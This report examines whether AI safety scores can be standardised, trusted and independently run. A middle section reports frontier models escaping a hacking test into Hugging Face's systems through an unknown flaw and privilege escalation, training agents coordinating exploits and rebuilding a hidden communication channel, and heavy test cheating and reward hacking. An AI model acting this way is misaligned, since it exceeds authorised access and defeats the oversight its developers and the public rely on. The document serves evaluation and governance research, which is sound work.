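The Center for AI Safety, which now publishes the Risk Index, ran the first large check of this kind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks in areas such as maths, medicine and common sense. They applied principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. That sum captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of each model's general capability. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

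| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge of chemistry, hacking or biology | −81% to −88% |

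For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could improve on any of the first three tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. About half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability.

The last row matters most for a misuse score. The biology figure is −87.5%, and squaring it suggests that general capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in the biology rankings. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model that knows more science usually knows more virology, and its danger score should rise. Ren and colleagues don't consider these tests prone to safetywashing, since a bigger model looks worse on them. But a regulator could mostly predict the biology ranking from general benchmarks, so she would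 learn little from it about whether a model is unusually dangerous in biology. The problem may be smaller among frontier models, because the 26 models tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. With a range that wide, almost any two tests of knowledge will rank the models similarly.

General ability can also make two biology tests seem to confirm each other. Suppose the tests have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. The correlation that remains after removing general ability is

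$$\frac{0.85 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.21$$

With these invented numbers, the two tests share very little that is specific to biology.

The choice of formula matters too. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ranking models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy.

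Another problem is that safety tests with the same label often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for their main analysis. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders, but among the benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near zero or below. The marking method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the label did, especially when language models did the marking. Several published safety scores also rely on language models for marking, which could explain some of the agreement between those scores, though probably not the very large gaps between the best and worst models.

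Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a word like "refusal" can cover several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports this reading. Three separate factors explain 77% of the variation in 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. One factor has three tests of refusing harmful requests at one end and a test of over-refusal at the other. This factor is a scale from strict to permissive, which the four models in Scale AI's Fortress results also seemed to follow. A developer could move its model along this scale by making it refuse more of everything.

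Tests of agents disagree as well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which asks models to judge whether records of agents' work are safe, it was the worst at recognising harmless records because it labelled nearly all of them unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69 on R-Judge, higher than five real models. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails.

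Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. The correlation between the two benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. Most comparisons of frontier models include fewer than seven.

One of their results is more encouraging. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this suggests that a narrowly defined safeguard score can pass the first check, and it modestly supports the view that one score per risk is possible. Designers of a standard could require both agreement with a second test in a different format and a published correlation with general capability among models of similar strength.

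### From the test to the laboratory

By early 2025, models had outscored experts on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A result like this shows that the model can correctly answer questions written by specialists, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to use a right one.

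*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

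Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

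This result doesn't rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. The actual rate was much lower, so they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about large effects. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval is about half that, so a fivefold uplift on a typical laboratory task is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

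An attack needs many steps, so small gains at each step could multiply. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the total uplift would be 1.42⁵, or almost six times. The trial shows no sign of this compounding, since the pooled analysis put the uplift for the core sequence at 1.32. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule it out.

Uplift has been much larger on tasks done at a keyboard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. CSIS cites another in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds can make the change in probability sound larger than it is. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% chance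 of success to 34%, and a 50% chance to 82%.

Novices don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, even before they enter a laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55–61% without a human. The novices may have used older models, so the real gap could be smaller, but the results still suggest that the score of a model working alone is a poor estimate of how well a novice will do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and both together, which would measure the gap directly.

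Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little in the laboratory. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work by hand. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But the models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the task that involved assembling DNA. SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 are more accurate (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

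This makes the trial a weaker guide to current models. If the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, better models will change little, but if it was bad advice, uplift may already be higher than it was in the trial. Only another trial can settle the question, because accurate advice doesn't guarantee that people can complete the experiment. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

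Even a perfect repeat of the trial would leave out some kinds of attackers. Its participants were students working for hourly pay, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. Some attackers may not need manual laboratory skills. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The novice trial can't show how useful a model is to someone with such a robot.

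### Break-ins that no score predicted

Hacking scores can be checked more directly, because models under test have already caused real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. They used a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves more privileges and moved from one system to another. CSIS reports that other frontier models have since escaped from controlled hacking tests.

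None of the published indices, grades or leaderboards seems to have flagged the OpenAI models beforehand. Concordia AI's indices from late 2025 had rated GPT models as consistently low risk, including for cyber offence and loss of control. In the month of the break-in, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result could be entirely correct and still give no warning of the break-in, because resistance to malicious users has little to do with what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything. OpenAI's own grades came closer, since in February it had treated a model as High for hacking capability. But those grades covered what a model could do, not whether it would do it unprompted, which was the surprise.

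The best public warning was the unusual amount of cheating that METR reported for Sol in June. Some of it involved exploiting flaws in the test environment, as happened on a larger scale in July. But METR published the cheating as a problem with measuring the model's time horizon. A reader who looked only at the headline figure of 11.3 hours would have missed the warning.

OpenAI had private warnings too. According to CSIS's timeline, weeks before the attack, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. Developers usually publish safety scores when they release a model, so even a very good score would have come too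 late for harm that happened during training and testing. A standard that covers propensity would need results from before release and a rule for reporting incidents like the outage.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it. The test is sensible, but its designers already knew about the break-in. Whether it can predict anything depends on the next incidents and on whether Astra recognised that it was being tested.

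Independent testers could keep a register of serious incidents, with the scores that each model had beforehand. Even a few cases would help. If a score had no predictive value, the model responsible for an incident would fall in the worse half of the ranking about half the time, and the chance of that happening in five out of five incidents would be about 3%. The register would also have to record how much people use each model, because a popular model will have more incidents than an equally safe one that few people use.

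### What a clean result proves

Many of the most reassuring safety results are zeros, such as no successful jailbreak or no break-out. Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero. The highest rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 1,000 failures in a row 5% of the time:

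$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

This sounds very safe, but an attacker can make many attempts. If each one is an independent random draw from the same collection, the chance of at least one success is at most:

| Attempts by the attacker | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The last figure follows from the definition of the bound. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could have up to a 95% chance of success, however many attempts that is. This is an upper limit, and the true chance may be zero. To lower the limit for 1,000 attempts to 5%, testers would need about 58,000 attempts in a row without a success. If a regulator wanted no more than 0.1% of attackers who make 1,000 attempts to get through, testers would need about three million.

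These numbers are correct only if the testers notice every successful attack. If their grader missed a quarter of them, the bound on the true rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. Similar attacks are a bigger problem, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the 1,000 attacks came in 100 groups of ten near-copies, the testers would have only about 100 independent results, and the bound would be 3%.

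The bound applies only to random draws from the testers' collection, so it doesn't cover a cleverer attacker. If a collection of 100 million attacks contains 10,000 that work, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. But someone who understands why those 10,000 work can go straight to one, and someone who invents a new kind of attack isn't drawing from the collection. In FAR.AI's tests, hand-built attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-built attacks failed on the two strongest models, which is useful extra evidence, but no formula turns one red-teamer's failure into a limit on what others could do.

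The same calculation applies to propensity. If an agent stays within its limits in 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of serious violations could still be 0.3%. Over a million real tasks, that would be 3,000 violations.

### Crash tests and catastrophes

People who want a standard safety score often have in mind something like the star ratings from car crash tests. Testers crash a new car into a barrier, measure the forces on the dummies and publish a rating that any buyer can understand. The ratings are credible partly because other people can check them against real crashes. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, so researchers can compare death rates in cars with good and bad ratings, after allowing for weight, mileage and drivers' ages.

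The record of deaths also shows what a test has missed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied serious crashes involving cars with good ratings. In 2012, it added a test in which only the outer front corner of the car hits the barrier, and many well-rated models did badly.

Biological catastrophes offer no such feedback. Suppose one model adds a risk of one successful attack per century, and another adds one per thousand years. The chance of a decade without an attack is about 90% with the first model and 99% with the second. After ten years without an attack, a regulator who initially thought a model was equally likely to be either kind would be only 52% confident that it was the safer one, and the model would be long obsolete.

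Hacking is somewhere in between. Intrusions are common, and victims often keep detailed logs, so researchers could check whether models with worse scores are used in more of them. Security specialists already do something similar with EPSS, checking its forecasts against whether attackers exploit a flaw within 30 days. But it is hard to work out which model an attacker used, and the largest attacks, such as one that disables a country's power grid, are too rare to provide a useful record.

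For rare catastrophes, the main substitute is a quantitative risk model, like those engineers use for nuclear reactors. The modeller divides the path to harm into steps, gives each step a probability and a range of uncertainty, and combines them, often by simulating thousands of cases. The formula for residual risk from misuse is a very simple model of this kind. Tests and trials can inform two of its terms, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards and the uplift. Estimates of the number of attackers and the harm have to come from records of past attacks, intelligence and epidemiology. Where data is missing, modellers usually have to rely on expert judgement.

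Trials are too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, using models that have already been through trials, and applying it to new models. This would turn a score into a forecast that a later trial could prove wrong, as the second check requires. But researchers have run very few trials, and a new frontier model will usually be more capable than any model used to fit the regression.

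Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to check harmless stand-in tasks against similar tasks before using the stand-ins to predict results on dangerous ones. They suggest that a stand-in should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on the similar tasks, which is a low bar because it could leave three-quarters unexplained.

Expert judgement also needs checking, and the novice trial offered a rare chance to do so. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters overestimated how easy the work was and how much the models would help. One trial with nine successes can't show that such forecasts are always too high, but it is a good reason to publish forecasts separately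 from measured inputs.

Forecasters also estimated how uplift would affect the likelihood of an outbreak, which no trial could measure. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling would follow if novices accounted for a quarter of the existing risk and only their share grew fivefold, since 0.75 + 1.25 is twice the original total. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but stating the assumption lets others challenge it. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may reflect better information, but they could also have converged on a wrong answer.

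A risk model's output is only as precise as these inputs. Suppose the number of attackers, the share who get through and the uplift could each be ten times higher or lower than the best estimate. If the errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the uncertainty, the product could be about 54 times higher or lower. An estimate that an AI model adds one attack per century could then mean anything from one every two years to one every 5,400 years.

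Comparing two models is easier than estimating the risk from either one. If both face the same attackers and a successful attack would do the same harm, those two numbers cancel:

$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \frac{b_A\,u_A}{b_B\,u_B}$$

Here *b* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards and *u* is the uplift. These are the two inputs that tests and trials can help to estimate, so a risk model might support a ranking even when its absolute figures are too uncertain to use. But the other terms don't cancel if the models attract different attackers, as a free open-weight model and a hosted model that requires identity checks almost certainly would.

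## Who could run the score and be trusted

To compare two models against the same attackers, someone has to measure how many get past each model's safeguards and how much the model then helps them. A developer whose model scores badly will question the result, and so will a government whose companies do worse than a rival country's. Whoever runs the score needs access to every model, somewhere to keep dangerous questions secret for years, and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing developers.

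### Five designs

| | Power to get access | Independence | Expertise | Funding | Secrecy of tests | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Members only | Weak | Strong | Members' fees | Poor, since members build the models | Weak |
| Independent raters | By invitation, except for public products | Varies | Strong, but few people | Grants or clients | Good | Fair |
| Evaluators' associations | None of their own | Fair | Strong | Small | They hold no tests | Fair |
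| Government institutes | Mostly by agreement | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Strong, with secret intelligence | Taxes | Best | Good among allies |
| Audits required by law | Strong | Depends on who picks the auditor | Largely untried | Usually the developer | Good, but auditors may run no tests | Stops at the border |

The Frontier Model Forum already does some of the work a score would need. Its members share a virology test, and it has drafted a scale for jailbreaks. But if it published the score, it would sometimes have to announce that one of the companies funding it had released the most dangerous model on the market. It also has no authority over non-members such as DeepSeek. It seems much better suited to writing definitions than to grading its own members.

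Independent raters have produced most of the outside results that readers can compare today. Some are nonprofits, such as SecureBio and METR, and others are businesses, such as Gray Swan. Their main weakness is that a developer can deny them access to anything it doesn't sell to the public.

Two associations try to strengthen the raters' position. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes the AEF-1 conditions, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has its own director of standards. Either could accredit evaluators without testing models itself, much as accreditation bodies do with medical laboratories. If every good evaluator refused to work on worse terms, developers would have nobody credible to name in a system card. But an evaluator that accepted worse terms would get the work, and SecureBio went ahead with its four days on GPT-6 Astra. The AI Evaluator Forum would also be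 accrediting its own members. According to NPR, the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the evaluators that founded the forum.

Government institutes can lawfully hold dangerous material and draw on intelligence about real attackers, but they mostly rely on developers to volunteer access to unreleased models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that even the June 2026 presidential order on government review before release set up a voluntary scheme. Institutes also belong to governments that want their own companies to win. In September 2025, CAISI, the American institute, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The finding may well be right, but few people in Beijing would accept it from an American institute.

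A joint result from institutes in two countries would be more convincing, and countries already accept each other's results in computer security. Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products, at least at the lower levels of scrutiny. China is not among them, so even a successful arrangement like this for AI might leave out some of the most important developers.

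### Evaluators with ties to developers

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about deployment and talk to staff. They will attack models to find weaknesses, assess alignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

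This is far more access than four days with a finished model, and it could provide much of what a propensity score needs. The obvious problem is that Anthropic pays the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that evaluation shouldn't be funded this way. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that Anthropic justified direct funding by the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

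Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, NPR reported. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Neither company's press release mentioned this. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The evaluation fees are probably the smaller worry. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's billion,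 that would be about 0.3% of its revenue each year. Accenture has much more to lose if it falls out with the makers of the AI tools its clients want.

There is still a reasonable case for the arrangement, because the field consists of a few dozen mostly small organisations and a large firm can hire quickly. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive. Anthropic plans to name other evaluators, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

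But embedded evaluation won't produce a comparable score by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. One team might read every training log at one company while another team sees only summaries at a second. For now, embedding evaluators does more to make a developer's own claims credible than to help compare developers.

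METR, which was in talks to join part of Anthropic's programme at its own expense, has weaker financial ties to AI companies but closer personal ones. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. According to NPR, it has disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs these ties against the skills it needs. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

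METR also depends on developers for computing. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits, according to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free, and METR used them to run a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests this changed METR's findings, but an investigator with a smaller budget would also have needed free credits.

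Gray Swan ranks Nvidia's models and is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results support this, because Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking, and one was the worst for prompt injection. The joint benchmarks may cause a bigger problem later. Nvidia helped write them and knows what they contain, so if its next models do well on them, readers won't know whether the models are safer or just better prepared. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model did best on reward hacking. That isn't evidence of bias either, but whoever runs a standard score would have to publish such links beside the ranking.

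Some of these ties are unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they evaluate. A rule against all personal contact would exclude many qualified evaluators. Rules about money are more practical, and another industry has already tested them.

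### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when Moody's began charging borrowers instead. S&P did the same for company bonds in 1974. Accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

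In the 2000s, banks packaged home loans into securities and needed the top grade, AAA, to sell them to cautious investors. A few banks brought rating agencies most of this business, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. The agencies also assumed in their models that a nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006, 83% later lost that rating.

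Regulators had made the damage worse by writing the ratings into their rules. For example, banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a wrong grade both misled investors and weakened the banks' protection against losses.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that inspects each registered rating agency every year. The act also required agencies to publish their track records and keep sales staff away from ratings, and it required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The European Union made one authority responsible for supervising agencies. Congress also considered the most direct remedy, a board that would assign an agency to each complex security so that the bank couldn't choose. It asked the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

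The evidence on whether the reforms helped is mixed. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after Dodd-Frank, agencies gave company bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies, which borrowers still choose and pay, seem to have become more careful about their reputations without becoming more accurate.

Even if payment by results is banned, an auditor can have a financial reason to go easy on a developer. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report creates a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor an expected $5 million, even though no payment depends on the report's findings. Most of this pressure would go away if the developer couldn't choose its auditor.

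The mortgage ratings failed within a few years, but a biased score for biological risk could last much longer before anyone had proof that it was wrong.

### What the laws require

No law passed so far creates a common score. Most call for an outsider to check whether a developer has kept its own promises.

| Arrangement | Status | What outsiders check | Common tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | No |
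| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Whatever a willing client asks a state-designated verifier to assess | No, each verifier proposes its own |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | Compliance with state law, by registered auditors | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission's powers since August 2026 | The developer's risk assessment, and the model itself if the Commission chooses | Not yet, though the Act calls for standardised methods |
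| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Whether internal controls work | No, though the companies are to agree on standards |

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

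The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to review them at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published framework, including thresholds that the developer sets. Two companies could therefore both pass while using very different definitions of a dangerous model, and neither audit would have to include a new test of a model.

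TechNet, a technology trade group, raised a related objection, quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do such audits. He is probably right about checking whether a company followed its procedures, but it is less clear that an accounting firm could judge whether a biology test was any good.

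Illinois's penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. Even for a developer at the revenue minimum, $3 million is 0.6% of annual sales.

Two parts of the Illinois law could still help a common score. Developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make the summaries easier to compare. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But researchers couldn't use the state's yearly report to match incidents with earlier scores, because the state has to anonymise and combine the incidents.

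SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September 2026, tells a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028 (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use. It may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, but they have some reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

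An earlier draft of the law came closer to common tests. The California State Assembly's analysis of that draft describes a state commission on AI standards and safety, and audits "in accordance with an advanced safety standard". The final law has no such commission, but it requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and these groups could still agree on shared tests.

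The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI rules must register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for a list of auditors and the staff to police it, but not for testing models.

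The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Draft rules would extend its access further.

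The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't list the tests. The Code of Practice adds some detail for companies that sign it, but they choose their own tests and set their own limits for acceptable risk. They are supposed to use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025.

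Neither the Act nor the Code yet provides a common score. But of these arrangements, only the EU's allows a public body to test a hosted model without the developer's consent. The Commission could produce a common score without a new law by running the same tests on every model. It might have to justify this, because the Act provides for its evaluations when other information is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk, and routinely scoring every release would stretch that wording.

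In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord could lead to shared tests if they want them.

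Follow-up since then has been limited. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring expect it to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. On 6 November, Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still a good one, and California's registry is the closest thing to an answer in American law.

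### A blueprint for biological misuse

A common score could start at the lower biology threshold, which covers helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Each score would apply to one deployment configuration.

Testers would spend a fixed amount of effort trying to jailbreak the product as users encounter it, then ask it a set of secret laboratory questions. The score would be the percentage it answered correctly. They would then repeat the questions with the safeguards off. A hosted model might score 3% with its safeguards and 60% without them. An equally capable open-weight model would score 60% both times if a competent person could remove its safeguards. This method measures capability and safeguards together, so nobody has to decide how to weight the two or assume that the answers that get past the safeguards are typical.

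#### Who holds the tests and who runs them

Two government institutes in different countries would each hold a bank of questions, written to the same specification by separate teams of virologists. The institutes would keep the answer keys and mark the answers. Neither government could change a result without creating a discrepancy with the result from the other bank. A developer that hosts its own model can see the questions sent to it, so contracts would have to forbid the developer from keeping them, and the institutes would retire some questions after every round.

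Accredited laboratories would run the tests. For each model, the institutes would choose two at random from those without a conflict of interest. Random assignment is the remedy that the SEC never adopted for credit ratings. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay for the laboratories and the computing. A developer could object to a laboratory only by stating a conflict of interest. The researchers' three conditions for embedded evaluators would also be a sensible minimum for the laboratories.

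The draw would work badly at first because so few laboratories are qualified. With only three on the list, each would test two-thirds of all models, and developers would soon know all three laboratories well. The draw would still stop a developer from dropping a laboratory after a bad result.

#### How the laboratories check each other

Both laboratories would test the new model with both question banks, and would also run the same open-weight reference model. If their results for the reference model differed, one laboratory's setup would probably be at fault. If only their results for the new model differed, they might have had different access to it or put different effort into elicitation.

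Analytical chemists have a standard way to decide how much disagreement is too much. Several laboratories measure the same thing, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of their results. Two laboratories should then differ by less than

$$2.8\,s_R$$

about 95% of the time. The factor is 1.96 × √2, because each laboratory's result has its own error.

In the institutes' first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean scores on school-level maths problems were 96.4, 94.8 and 96.2, so $s_R$ is about 0.9 and the limit is about 2.4 points. With Singapore's original score of 89.9, the limit would have been more than nine points. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate, and they would probably disagree more on a biology test where models refuse some questions than they do on maths.

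If the two laboratories' results differed by more than the limit, a third would repeat the test. Otherwise, the higher result would stand, because a capability score is meant to show the best performance testers can get. Using the higher result would raise scores slightly, but by a similar amount for every developer, since two laboratories would test each model.

#### Appeals, expiry and publication

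A developer would see its results ten business days before publication. It could appeal if the laboratory had tested the wrong version, used a broken setup or marked answers wrongly, but not on the grounds that the threshold was too strict. A laboratory that hadn't tested the model would rerun the disputed questions, mixed with others so that it couldn't tell which were disputed. If an answer key was wrong, the institutes would correct every model's score, not just the appellant's. If an appeal was still open on the publication date, the score would be published on time with a note.

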